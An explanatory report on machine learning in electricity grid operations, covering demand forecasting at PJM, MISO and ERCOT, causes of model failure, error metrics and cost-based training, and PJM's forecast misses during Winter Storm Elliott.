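# Failure modes of machine learning in electricity grid operations and energy dispatch

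## How a power grid is run and where machine learning is used

An electricity grid carries power from the plants that generate it to the homes and businesses that use it, first over long-distance transmission lines and then over local wires. Across much of North America, a grid operator runs the transmission system for a region, though it rarely owns plants or lines. It forecasts demand, runs the wholesale markets in which plants sell their output, tells each plant how much to produce, and keeps the flow on every line within safe limits. PJM is the largest grid operator in the United States, ERCOT (the Electric Reliability Council of Texas) serves about 90% of demand in Texas, and MISO (the Midcontinent Independent System Operator) covers parts of 15 states and the Canadian province of Manitoba.

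Grid operators have done this work with computers for decades, mostly using conventional software such as optimisation programs, statistical regressions and fixed rules that engineers wrote. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data, is most established in demand forecasting. Utilities, plant owners and traders also use it for jobs ranging from inspecting power lines to bidding in markets. The learned model is one of many components, and when something goes wrong, the fault is often in another component.

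### Frequency, reserves and line limits

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so supply has to match demand at every moment. Frequency shows how well it does. North American grids run on alternating current that completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz), and most large generators are heavy machines that spin in step with one another. If a plant fails and demand suddenly exceeds supply, the remaining machines make up the difference out of their own rotational energy. That slows them down, and frequency falls. The initial rate of fall is

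$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ the missing power and $E$ the energy stored in the spinning machines. Take a grid whose machines hold 200,000 megawatt-seconds and which loses 2,000 megawatts (MW), roughly two large nuclear reactors. Frequency starts to fall at 0.3 Hz per second, and with no response at all it would reach 59.7 Hz in about a second. In Texas, as Butler (2026), in *ERCOT Operations*, explains, 59.7 Hz is the lowest permitted setting for the relays of large customers who sell ERCOT the service of dropping off the grid automatically. Far below that level, other relays start to disconnect power plants to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse.

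Because nobody in a control room can act within a second, grid operators hold reserves, which are capacity kept ready to cover forecast errors and sudden failures. Some reserves respond automatically within seconds, while others need ten minutes or half an hour. ERCOT tracks how much capacity can respond immediately. When that amount falls below 3,000 MW, ERCOT can call on customers who have contracted to cut their use in an emergency, and if such measures run out, it has to impose blackouts. By Butler's rule of thumb, one megawatt serves about 250 homes at peak hours, so 3,000 MW would serve about 750,000.

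MISO had to take emergency steps of this kind during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. It declared two emergencies on January 24, which gave it access to plants' emergency output ranges, customer curtailments and emergency purchases. MISO's *Missouri Public Service Commission Update* (2026) lists forecasting errors among the difficulties, along with unavailable plants and low wind output. The list does not separate errors in demand forecasts, which MISO makes partly with neural networks, from errors in wind forecasts, so it does not show whether machine learning contributed.

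Besides balancing supply and demand across the region, the grid operator has to make sure the lines can carry the power to where it is used. A line that carries too much current heats up, expands and sags, and may touch a tree. Power flows along all available paths according to their electrical properties, regardless of what the sales contracts specify. To relieve a congested line, the operator usually has to raise output at some plants and lower it at others. When a line fails, its flow immediately shifts to neighbouring lines.

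Under the N-1 rule, the grid must survive the loss of any single major component without overloads or a cascade. Suppose two identical lines, each with a limit of 1,000 MW, carry 600 MW each. If one fails, the other has to carry 1,200 MW, which is over its limit. The pair may therefore carry no more than 1,000 MW in total, ignoring the higher ratings that many grid operators allow for short periods. Operators deliberately run lines well below capacity for this reason, but a cost-minimising program will use the spare capacity unless its constraints prevent it.

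### One operating day

Work on a given day's supply starts about a week ahead, with the demand forecast. MISO's (2024) slides for a conference of Indiana's utility regulator describe two demand forecasts. One is hourly, covers the next seven days and is updated every 15 minutes. The other is in five-minute steps, covers the next six hours and is updated every five minutes. The inputs are past demand, live measurements that arrive every two seconds, the type of day, and the weather (temperature, humidity, wind, cloud, sunshine and rain). A neural network and a linear regression turn these into a forecast, which staff can adjust by hand before it goes out. Errors in the weather forecast carry over into the demand forecast. In MISO's experience, a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can put the demand forecast out by as much as 2,000 MW, and summer is the most sensitive season.

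The day-ahead market runs on the day before delivery. Plant owners submit offers for each hour of the next day, and the companies that supply customers submit bids to buy. A plant's offer commonly has three parts: the cost of starting up, the cost of running at minimum output, and a price for each further block of energy. Software then searches for the cheapest combination of plants that meets the bids, the reserve requirement and the line limits. The result largely determines unit commitment, the decision about which plants to switch on. This decision must be made hours or days ahead because big steam plants are slow to start.

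Buyers in that market may bid for less electricity than their customers will use. The grid operator therefore runs a reliability check. It repeats the calculation using its own demand forecast instead of the bids, and orders more plants to start if the first result falls short. If this forecast is too low, the error becomes harder to correct as the hours pass, because it becomes too late to start the slower plants. MISO makes its forward commitments more than 16 hours ahead, revises them between 16 and 4 hours ahead, and does a final look-ahead run less than three hours ahead, when only fast-starting plants can still help.

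During the day itself, control room operators, the certified staff on shift, work through the energy management system (EMS). This is the suite of software that gathers measurements from across the network, displays them and runs the security calculations. Meters drift, fail and contradict one another, so the EMS includes a state estimator, a program that finds the set of voltages $x$ across the network that best fits all the measurements at once. It minimises

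$$\sum_i \left(\frac{z_i - h_i(x)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

where $z_i$ is a measurement, $h_i(x)$ is what that meter ought to read if the voltages were $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the meter's typical error. This is classical statistics, not machine learning. The EMS then checks the N-1 rule by removing each major component in turn from the estimated network and recalculating the flows.

Dispatch, which happens about every five minutes, sets how much each running plant or battery produces. An optimisation program uses the short-term forecast, the plants' offers and the line limits to compute the cheapest safe set of outputs. The same calculation produces the wholesale prices, so a bad input can cost money even when the electricity supply is unaffected. ERCOT calls its version security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED).

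Demand changes between dispatch runs. Automatic frequency control compares the measured frequency with its target every few seconds and sends small corrections to selected plants. The governor on each turbine acts even faster. It opens a valve when the turbine slows, without a signal from the control room.

Protective relays are the last and fastest layer of control. They sit beside the equipment, measure current, voltage or frequency, and open a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second when a reading crosses a set threshold. They respond the same way whether a storm or a bad computer recommendation caused the overload, so they guard against errors in the layers above them. However, successive relay trips can also spread a cascade, even when each relay works as designed. A learned controller that acted at the speed of a relay would leave people no time to catch its mistakes, whereas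 they have hours to catch one in the next day's forecast.

### How the models learn

Most machine learning on the grid is supervised learning, in which a model is trained on past cases with known answers. For a demand forecast, the inputs might be the weather and hour, and the answer the recorded demand. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the answers. The developer then tests the model on cases held back from training. In a neural network, the adjustable numbers include the weights on connections between layers of simple arithmetic units. A random forest averages the results of many decision trees, each a flowchart of yes-or-no questions.

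Even simple models can forecast demand fairly accurately. In a classroom example in *Artificial Intelligence*, Dziho (2026) of Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in the ERCOT region, compared four basic models on ERCOT's hourly demand for 2023 and 2024. Dziho reported an average error of 480 MW, on a system whose peaks run from 70,000 to 85,000 MW, without using weather data or a holiday calendar. The models worked because demand follows regular patterns and depends heavily on its own recent past, a dependence Dziho rightly listed as a limitation.

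In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns without being given the right answers. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty for each, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total over time. An agent that runs a grid battery might receive the profit from each charge and discharge as its reward. Operators would not allow trial and error on a live transmission network, so developers train these agents in simulators, and the simulator's quality limits how good the agent can be. Grid operators have also begun planning to use large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, mostly as assistants to staff.

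### Four causes of failure

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. A demand model trained before large data centres arrived in a region will forecast too low once they connect. According to Butler, in May 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was tracking about 438,000 MW of large loads seeking connection, about 89% of them data centres, compared with a record peak demand of 85,508 MW. Much of that may never be built, but even a small part of it would make old training data a poor guide. The problem is not unique to machine learning, since a linear regression fitted to the same old data would also go wrong.

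A misspecified objective is a training or optimisation target that leaves out or misweights something its users care about. Suppose one forecast misses by 500 MW in each of ten hours, while another misses by 100 MW in nine of those hours and by 3,000 MW in the tenth. The second has the lower average error, 390 MW against 500 MW. But reserves routinely cover a steady 500 MW miss, while a 3,000 MW miss may exhaust them. Squaring the errors, averaging them and taking the square root gives large misses more weight. By this measure, called root-mean-square error, the second forecast is worse, at 953 MW against 500 MW. Dziho's demonstration model has an average error of 480 MW and a root-mean-square error of 670 MW.

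Models that sort cases into classes have the same problem. In another of Dziho's exercises, a model that flagged points at risk of abnormal voltage on a small test network was right 84% of the time but missed 5 of the 21 points that were at risk. Plain accuracy gives a missed danger and a false alarm the same weight, though few grid operators would consider them equally bad.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the demand forecast implies that no spare plants will be needed this evening, but measured demand has been 1,500 MW above the forecast since four o'clock. A control room operator shows automation bias by leaving the spare plants off because the forecast is usually right, or by never looking at the measurements because no alarm has sounded.

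Ordinary faults in data, software and equipment would occur with or without a learned model. Parakkuth (2025), in *Projects and Technology Update*, reported an example to a committee of ERCOT's board. On October 14, 2025, a short-term demand forecast from an external source jumped unexpectedly by 3,000 MW. A control room operator noticed, and staff tried to switch to ERCOT's internal forecast, but a defect in the EMS blocked the switch. The wrong figure went into dispatch and pushed up prices between 8:10 and 8:15 p.m. ERCOT did not detect the price spike within its two-business-day deadline for corrections. Programmers fixed the defect two weeks later.

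Parakkuth did not specify what kind of model produced either forecast or why the external one jumped, so a learned model may have caused the original spike. The fallback, the simpler method or procedure that takes over when a model fails, broke down for a reason unrelated to machine learning, so retraining the model or giving it a better objective would not have made the switch work.

ERCOT's dispatch program had failed three times in the week before. It stopped for about half an hour on October 7 because of an unusual offer curve, and again on October 8 because of empty values in a plant's offer. On October 12 it produced invalid results for one five-minute interval. Parakkuth traced all three failures to defects in conventional optimisation software. ERCOT also reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, its August 2025 review of the technology, that most pricing anomalies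 in its real-time market came from erroneous inputs to dispatch, and that some could go undetected for more than six months.

### What is in use and what is on trial

Demand forecasting is the most successful application of machine learning in grid operations, according to Zheng's *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, a presentation from ISO New England, the region's grid operator. ERCOT described adoption across the industry as ranging from minimal use to full integration. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) called on operators to coordinate the scattered work on new tools that would support decisions in future control centres or run autonomous power systems.

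MISO has used neural networks in its demand forecasts since 2013, and they now cover everything from the next five minutes to a week ahead. These forecasts feed unit commitment and dispatch, so a learned model already influences which plants run across the middle of the continent, though only through conventional optimisation software and subject to adjustment by staff. More recently, in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025), researchers from MISO and five universities worked on forecasting demand at single points on the network instead of across whole zones, which is harder because demand at one point is less regular. In January 2026, MISO announced a partnership with Microsoft. The planned uses include predicting and responding to weather-related disruptions and planning transmission lines, according to Reuters' *Microsoft works with major US electric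 grid operator* (2026).

ERCOT's review of August 2025 listed two machine learning tools in service. One forecasts how much charge the region's batteries hold, individually and in total, and the other forecasts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can vary their use. Both forecast two hours, one day and one week ahead. They average the results of seven methods, most of them based on decision trees, and ERCOT added a separate neural network for some extreme weather conditions. Staff see the forecasts in a web tool for analysing problems in the market. Market anomaly detection still used fixed rules, and its machine learning replacement was in development, although the review counts it among the techniques "already deployed".

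Most of what ERCOT has published since then concerns organisation and plans. It launched a research and prototyping programme in September 2025 (ERCOT, 2025) and later created a department for data and AI. *Grid Transformation Update* (Tirupati, 2025) lists machine learning for optimal power flow, the central calculation in dispatch, among the programme's research initiatives. Machine learning is attractive here for its speed. ERCOT had explained that the existing calculation takes so long that staff must limit how many situations they study in real time.

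*Approval of the Company's Strategic Plan for AI* (Tirupati, 2026), presented to a board committee in April 2026, gives the fullest account of where ERCOT stood. The consultancy KPMG had rated the maturity of ERCOT's data and AI management at 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, and Tirupati described one weakness as "AI ahead of guardrails". The gaps still to close included an inventory of the company's models and mandatory safety checks before deployment. Those two gaps should matter more than the score to anyone who has to approve a system. The committee approved the plan unanimously. ERCOT's *General Session Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe 1.6 as ahead of industry peers, which implies that those peers were even less mature.

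The plan set out three generative AI applications for 2026: an agent to help bring new plants onto the system, a reviewer for studies of large loads, and a Control Center Operations Assistant. Only the assistant would be used in the control room, and in April it was a priority for the year, not a working tool. More recently, Walton (2026) reported in *Machine Learning Curves* in December that ERCOT has been working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for interconnection planning. That work concerns which new projects can connect to the grid, not its minute-to-minute operation.

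*First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) described a tool called HyperQ, built with Google's Tapestry project, that already helps PJM staff review applications to connect new plants. Khan also listed outage planning, fine-tuned forecasting and operator training as things AI tools can do, but did not claim that PJM had deployed them, and said that "autonomous operation of the grid" was not up for discussion. *AI in Power Systems* (ISON, 2024), a brief from a network of system operators, described automated decision support as being at the stage of scoping research, with possible uses including rapid N-1 checks and changes to the layout of the network.

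Utilities have moved faster on tasks outside the control room. According to Dziho, uses already in operation include drone inspection of lines with image-recognition models, health scores for equipment and satellite monitoring of trees near wires. Poor record-keeping may hold back further use as much as inaccuracy does. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. If the expert is right, utilities will often be unable to determine which of the four causes produced a failure.

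## Building and scoring a demand forecast

PJM forecasts hourly demand for the next seven days and updates the forecast every hour. In a presentation, PJM (2023) described this forecast as one of its first applications of machine learning. Staff gather the inputs and run several models on them, then control room operators choose among the results and adjust them. Mistakes can enter at any of these steps, or earlier, when somebody decides what counts as a good forecast and trains or buys a model on that basis.

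### Inputs

PJM buys weather forecasts from three vendors and averages them, giving more weight to those that have performed better. Otherwise its models use much the same inputs as MISO's: past demand, past weather and the type of day. PJM (2020) also lists the expected output of rooftop solar panels as an input. The panels sit behind customers' meters, so the grid operator sees only the drop in demand that they cause. If clouds arrive unexpectedly, demand on the grid rises even if customers are using no more electricity than before.

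As at MISO, temperature forecast errors cause the largest demand forecast errors in summer. Between July 2021 and July 2022, PJM's weekday daytime demand changed by as little as 400 MW per degree Fahrenheit in some temperature ranges, but by about 2,600 MW per degree on hot days. A three-degree error on a hot afternoon would therefore put the demand forecast off by about 7,800 MW, even with a perfect demand model. Staff can check whether the weather forecast or the demand model caused an error by running a backcast, which reruns the demand model with the actual weather. If the error disappears, the weather forecast caused it, and retraining the demand model would not fix it.

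The weather forecast may also come from machine learning. A newer kind of weather model learns patterns from decades of past weather instead of simulating the physics of the atmosphere. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Load Forecasting Initiative* describes the best of these as equal to or better than physical models on many measures.

### How PJM blends its models

PJM's 2023 presentation gives a total of 15 models and describes eight. *Load Forecasting Overview* (Anastasio, 2018) explains what each of the eight does. Four are neural networks. The basic one uses temperature, and a second replaces temperature with a humidity index in summer and wind chill in winter. The other two handle sudden changes in the weather. Two more of the eight search the records for similar past days, and one of these gives the control room operator several to choose from.

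The last two models are blends, which average the others and give the most weight to the best performers. They do best on average because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If one model is 1,000 MW too high and another is 600 MW too low, their simple average is 200 MW too high. Blending cannot cancel an error that all the models share, such as one in the weather forecast. The weights are also based on past performance, mostly on ordinary days.

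For that reason, among others, PJM has its control room operators choose the model. According to Anastasio, on ordinary days they often use the basic neural network, one of the blends or the similar-day search. For holidays they use the similar-day search, and in extreme weather they use the networks built for sudden changes. They then adjust the forecast by hand throughout the shift. Anyone evaluating such a system needs the raw model output as well as the adjusted forecast. If PJM stored only the adjusted forecast, nobody could tell whether an error came from the model or from the operator who corrected it.

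PJM uses the 6 p.m. forecast in its reliability check for the next day. The hourly forecast also affects dispatch, because PJM makes its five-minute forecast by drawing a smooth curve from recent measured demand to the hourly figures.

### From regression to pretrained models

The simplest model in common use is linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds the results. It needs extra terms to fit demand's U-shaped response to temperature, since people use more electricity when it is very cold or very hot. Gradient-boosted trees fit such curves easily. They are decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and XGBoost is a popular program for building them. Neural networks can also fit curves, and two kinds suit sequences of hours. The LSTM carries a memory forward from one hour to the next, while the Transformer weighs all the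 past hours against one another to find those most relevant to the forecast.

*Hourly Electricity Load Forecasting Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wu, Walter and Giacomoni, 2024) compared XGBoost, a plain neural network, an LSTM and a Transformer at PJM. It trained the models on seven years of history and moved the test forward month by month from April 2023 to May 2024. XGBoost was much faster than the others and slightly more accurate. In two comparisons for the whole region, its root-mean-square errors were 1,523 and 1,267 MW, compared with 1,909 and 1,835 MW for PJM's production forecast.

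XGBoost improved the forecast in every large zone except Dominion, the Virginia zone where data centres were pushing demand up. Wu and colleagues added a second XGBoost model that estimates the first one's bias from the forecast level and the hour. This substantially improved the Dominion forecast and had no effect on the forecasts for the other zones.

A model that tests well may still never enter service. XGBoost also forecast some of the power flows between PJM and its neighbours very well, and PJM planned to put that model into production. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) recounted in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* that PJM dropped the project because it had no dedicated staff to maintain the model. They noted that accuracy can decline so gradually that it is hard to know when to retrain a model or switch to the fallback.

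The choice of forecasting method seems to matter less than vendors might suggest. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods for forecasting demand in the German state of Baden-Württemberg up to four days ahead. The baseline copied demand from the last day of the same type (workday, Saturday, or Sunday and holiday). A standard Transformer was the best model and cut the baseline's error by 59.6%. But its error was only 8.3% lower than that of the next best type of model, an older kind of neural network, which cut the baseline's error by about 56%. Retraining every month instead of once a year also helped.

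The newest family is time-series models pretrained on data from many fields, which a user can apply to a new series without further training. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2026) described the evidence for such models as mixed. In the German test, the pretrained model Chronos-2 was the best of all at two to six hours ahead but made large errors around holidays. It forecast too much demand for Good Friday 2024, possibly because the previous public holiday had fallen on a Saturday and barely changed demand. It forecast demand correctly for Ascension Day but not for the long weekend that followed.

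Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, found a weakness that matters more to a buyer. They forecast California's demand a day ahead without information on the next day's temperatures and wind and solar output, with the true values, and with random errors added to those values. The added errors in the last column below were about as large as those of a simple statistical forecast of each input. The figures are average percentage errors. TimesNet is a neural network that they trained only on the data in question.

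| Model | No next-day inputs | Perfect next-day inputs | Noisy next-day inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, untuned | 2.72% | 2.47% | 3.25% |
| Chronos-2, tuned on local data | 2.55% | 2.13% | 2.60% |
| TimesNet | 3.08% | 2.40% | 2.50% |

The tuned Chronos-2 is easily the most accurate model with perfect next-day inputs, but with noisy ones it is less accurate than TimesNet, and both versions of Chronos-2 do worse than they did with no next-day inputs. A buyer who saw only the middle column would pick the wrong model for a control room, where next-day weather is always a forecast. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast errors may be unrealistically low, because they used weather data that would not have been available in time and assumed that demand measurements arrive immediately. Wu and colleagues did not specify which kind of weather data their test used. Buyers can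 avoid this mistake by asking for a test that uses archived weather forecasts, as they stood when the demand forecast would have been issued.

### What an average error hides

The usual score for a demand forecast is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. If $y_t$ is actual demand in hour $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ the forecast and $n$ the number of hours, then

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left|\frac{y_t-\hat{y}_t}{y_t}\right|$$

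Developers more often train models on the mean squared error, the square of the root-mean-square error. Percentage errors allow comparisons between large and small systems, but dividing by actual demand gives less weight to misses at peak demand, when spare capacity is scarcest. A miss of 1,500 MW counts as 2% on a night when demand is 75,000 MW, but only 1% at a peak of 150,000 MW.

New England's grid operator, ISO-NE, has aimed for a forecast error of 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% from June to August. The usual industry target is no more than 3%, according to S&P Global (2023). After the December 2022 storm, when errors reached 9%, Alison Silverstein, a consultant who had worked for federal and Texas energy regulators, told S&P Global that average error was a "wholly inappropriate" yardstick because the misses are what matter.

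PJM's demand forecasts for June 2026 had an average error of 1.63% over all hours and 2.09% at the daily peak, both well within the usual target (Smith and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*). But the forecast made the evening before missed the peak by more than 3% on eight of the 30 days. The worst misses were 7.47% too high and 6.00% too low. Smith and Kimmel attributed all eight misses to errors in the weather forecast.

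Suppose a buyer is choosing between two models. Model A misses by 2% every day for 100 days, while model B misses by 1.7% on 99 days and by 9% on the other. B has the lower average error, 1.77% against 2%. But if demand on the bad day is 150,000 MW, B misses by 13,500 MW and A by 3,000 MW.

In the earlier example of ten hourly misses, squared error favoured the safer forecast. Here it favours B, whose root-mean-square error is about 1.92%, compared with 2% for A. Even after squaring, B's one very bad day in a hundred does not outweigh the 99 days on which it is slightly better. To reject B, a buyer has to look at the largest miss and the number of hours in which the forecast fell short by more than the capacity held ready.

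Silverstein is right about reliability, but the average error should not be discarded altogether. The largest miss in a test depends heavily on whether a storm fell within the test period, so it is a poor guide to small differences between models. The average is steadier and gives some indication of everyday running costs, so a model should have to pass on both measures.

### A target based on cost

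Another defect of both MAPE and squared error is that they penalize overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, even though the consequences differ. Travis Kavulla of the power producer NRG Energy explained to S&P Global that an overestimate may lead operators to start plants that nobody needs, while an underestimate leads them to pass up slow-starting plants that would have been worth running.

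If the grid operator can put a price on each kind of error, it can work out how much capacity to schedule. Let $c_u$ be the cost of each missing megawatt, $c_o$ the cost of each surplus one, and $F(q)$ the probability that demand turns out to be no more than $q$. Suppose the operator has scheduled $q$ megawatts and considers adding one more. With probability $1-F(q)$ demand exceeds $q$, and the extra megawatt saves $c_u$. With probability $F(q)$ it is surplus and costs $c_o$. Adding capacity pays until the expected saving equals the expected cost:

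$$c_u\,(1-F(q)) = c_o\,F(q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(q^*) = \frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}$$

The best schedule is therefore a quantile of the demand distribution, the level that demand stays below with a given probability. If a missing megawatt costs \$900 for an hour and a surplus one costs \$100, that probability is 900/(900 + 100), so the best schedule is the 90th percentile. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2,000 MW, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations, or about 2,560 MW, above the median.

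This schedule reduces the expected cost of errors from about \$798,000 an hour to \$351,000, but it would lose a contest based on MAPE because its average miss is about 2,750 MW, compared with 1,600 MW for a schedule at the median. A developer can train a model to produce this schedule directly by penalizing each megawatt of under-forecast nine times as much as each megawatt of over-forecast.

The weak point of this method is $c_u$, the cost of a shortage. Raising it from \$900 to \$9,900 moves the answer to the 99th percentile, about 4,650 MW above the median. The cost also varies from one megawatt to the next, though the formula assumes it is constant. Reserves may cover the first thousand missing megawatts cheaply, while the last thousand may require cutting customers off. If the operator gets these costs wrong, the new objective will be misspecified, as the old one was.

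### Training on the cost of decisions

Decision-focused learning trains the forecasting model on the cost of the decisions that follow from its forecasts. For each past day, the model forecasts demand, an optimisation program schedules plants or batteries to meet the forecast, and the training procedure calculates what that schedule would have cost given what actually happened. The procedure then works back through the optimisation program to find how a small change in each forecast would have changed the cost, and adjusts the model to reduce it. Errors that would have caused a shortage therefore affect the training much more than errors that added no cost, perhaps because a cheap plant had spare capacity.

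*Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (2026) applied decision-focused learning to a microgrid, a small local network with its own solar panels and battery. The resulting forecasts of demand and solar output cut operating costs by 3.78% compared with forecasts from the same kind of model trained on squared error. When the connection to the main grid was constrained, the saving rose to 30.60%, and the decision-focused models almost eliminated the need to cut customers off. The system committed to its schedule a day ahead and could not revise it, so forecast errors cost more than they would for a grid operator that can adjust during the day.

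The gains have been smaller on larger systems. In *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios*, Manoharan (2026) trained one type of neural network on European data in two ways, for accuracy and for dispatch cost. Training for cost saved 2.82% to 5.19%. In a more exploratory test, a 12% improvement in the accuracy score changed costs by less than 0.1%. The study forecast renewable output rather than demand, and its simulated dispatch covered one period at a time, without unit commitment or reserves.

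A buyer should ask about one limitation of both results, which is that some of the reported savings may come simply from biasing the forecast in the safer direction. An operator could also do that by adding a better-chosen margin to an accurate forecast. A model trained on squared error predicts the average outcome, with no safety margin. Manoharan did subtract a margin from the renewable forecast, but fixed it at one standard deviation under both kinds of training.

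Training is also hard to scale because it has to solve the scheduling problem repeatedly. In *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems*, Xu and Teng (2026) reviewed nine earlier studies, none of which used a network with more than 14 nodes. Their own faster method handled a 24-hour problem on a standard 118-node test network and cut the time for one pass through the training data from 38.65 minutes to 9.55. PJM's network is far larger than this test network.

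### Why keep the forecast neutral

Grid operators already tend to err on the side of caution, usually by adjusting forecasts by hand. ERCOT told S&P Global that its day-ahead forecast is usually higher than actual demand because of its "conservative approach". Xu and Teng note that control room operators in California may deliberately change the demand forecast to make more flexible capacity available. Anyone approving a new model has to decide whether to build that caution into the forecast or add it as a separate margin.

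A grid operator is usually better off keeping the margin separate from the forecast, mainly because the same forecast has many uses. PJM uses its forecast for unit commitment, dispatch and decisions on whether plants and lines may shut down for maintenance, and also publishes it for its members. Adding 2,560 MW to the forecast might be sensible when deciding which plants to start tomorrow, but in dispatch it would schedule power that nobody will use, and in a maintenance review it could block a safe repair.

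A hidden margin also makes faults harder to find. A steady bias of 1,000 MW is a warning sign in a forecast that should average zero error, but it may go unnoticed for months in one that should run high by an amount that varies with the hour and the state of the network. Control room operators who do not know that the model already includes a margin may add their own. A model trained on decision costs also depends on the plants, line limits and prices in its training data, so the closure of a power plant can make its forecasts worse even if customers' behaviour has not changed.

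These objections matter less for a microgrid battery, where one owner uses the forecast for one purpose and pays for the errors. A grid operator can still get some of the same benefit by using decision costs to train only the margin added to the forecast. Staff could then inspect the margin, adjust it when costs change, or remove it without altering the forecast.

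## Demand forecasts in conditions the model has not seen

Staff usually size a safety margin from past forecast errors, so it covers errors like those they have already seen. In the earlier example, a margin of 2,560 MW was enough nine times out of ten. On December 23, 2022, PJM's forecast for the evening peak was about 10,000 MW too low, an error staff had no reason to expect from the record of ordinary days.

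### Why a fitted model fails outside its data

Training produces a function $f$ that turns inputs $x$, such as the temperature, the hour and recent demand, into a forecast. Let $g_{\text{old}}(x)$ be the average demand that went with those inputs in the training years, and $g_{\text{now}}(x)$ the average that goes with them today. If actual demand is $y$, and the model received inputs $\hat{x}$ instead of the true $x$, the miss splits exactly into four parts:

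$$y-f(\hat{x})=\underbrace{y-g_{\text{now}}(x)}_{\text{chance}}+\underbrace{g_{\text{now}}(x)-g_{\text{old}}(x)}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{g_{\text{old}}(x)-f(x)}_{\text{poor fit}}+\underbrace{f(x)-f(\hat{x})}_{\text{wrong inputs}}$$

A demand model fits worst on unfamiliar inputs, because it had little training data like them. The relation between inputs and demand can also change, so that the same weather on the same kind of day now goes with different demand. Unfamiliar inputs and changed relations are both forms of distribution shift. A wrong input is an ordinary data fault, and it can spoil a good model's forecast. A backcast, which reruns the model with the observed weather, measures the effect of wrong weather inputs directly. It cannot separate a changed relation from a poor fit, so staff need other evidence, such as whether the model's forecasts have also been wrong on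 ordinary days.

How a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs depends on its type. Suppose the coldest hour in the training data was 10°F, with demand of 130,000 MW, and demand rises by 1,000 MW for each degree below that, reaching 136,000 MW at 4°F. Gradient-boosted trees split inputs at thresholds and treat every temperature below the lowest threshold the same, so their forecast stays at about 130,000 MW. A linear regression continues its line and gets this case right, but it would forecast too high if every heater were already at full power at 8°F. A neural network also extends some trend beyond its data, but which trend depends on its design and training. XGBoost, which performed best in PJM's own comparison, is a gradient-boosted tree model and has the same limitation. That comparison averaged results over fourteen months, which is a weak test of how a model handles unfamiliar conditions.

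A combination of inputs can also be new even when each input is familiar. A model may have plenty of data on bitter cold and on Christmas, but none on a bitterly cold Christmas.

### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott reached PJM's region on Friday, December 23, 2022. Temperatures fell by 29 degrees Fahrenheit in 12 hours, compared with a previous record of 22 degrees in 2014. *Winter Storm Elliott Frequently Asked Questions* (PJM, 2023) reports that PJM under-forecast the peak by about 8% that day and 9% on Saturday, Christmas Eve. PJM said the forecasts were too low because "the model had never seen the conditions that occurred".

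PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) says that the demand forecasting models had trained on three years of history. *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance* (Sotkiewicz, 2023) lists the ten highest winter peaks in PJM's history up to then, the latest of which was in January 2019. If the three years ran up to the storm in December 2022, the training data included none of those peaks. They also included no Christmas Eve that fell on a Saturday, which had last happened in 2016.

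PJM's published forecasts drew on both neural networks and staff judgement. On December 22, staff raised the forecast for Friday's peak from 124,600 to 127,000 MW, which helped. On Friday, while they were preparing Saturday's forecast, demand was running below Friday's forecast. PJM had forecast too high on past holidays and had changed its methods to correct for that, so staff took the low demand for a holiday effect and expected it to last. Demand instead climbed steeply into the evening. PJM's account does not separate the models' errors from the staff's.

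Sotkiewicz, a critic of PJM's handling of the storm, traced how the forecast for each peak changed as it approached:

| Hour forecast | Time of forecast | Forecast (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 23, 6 p.m. | Dec. 22, 5:45 a.m. | 123,499 | −9.3% |
| | Dec. 22, 5:45 p.m. | 125,821 | −7.6% |
| | Dec. 23, 9:45 a.m. | 125,475 | −7.9% |
| | Dec. 23, 5:45 p.m. | 130,409 | −4.3% |
| Dec. 24, 8 a.m. | Dec. 23, 5:45 a.m. | 119,745 | −8.6% |
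| | Dec. 23, 5:45 p.m. | 120,177 | −8.3% |
| | Dec. 23, 11:45 p.m. | 126,155 | −3.7% |
| | Dec. 24, 5:45 a.m. | 129,244 | −1.4% |

The 6 p.m. forecast that PJM uses in its reliability check was about 8% too low for both days. By the time the error had shrunk, it was too late to start the slower plants.

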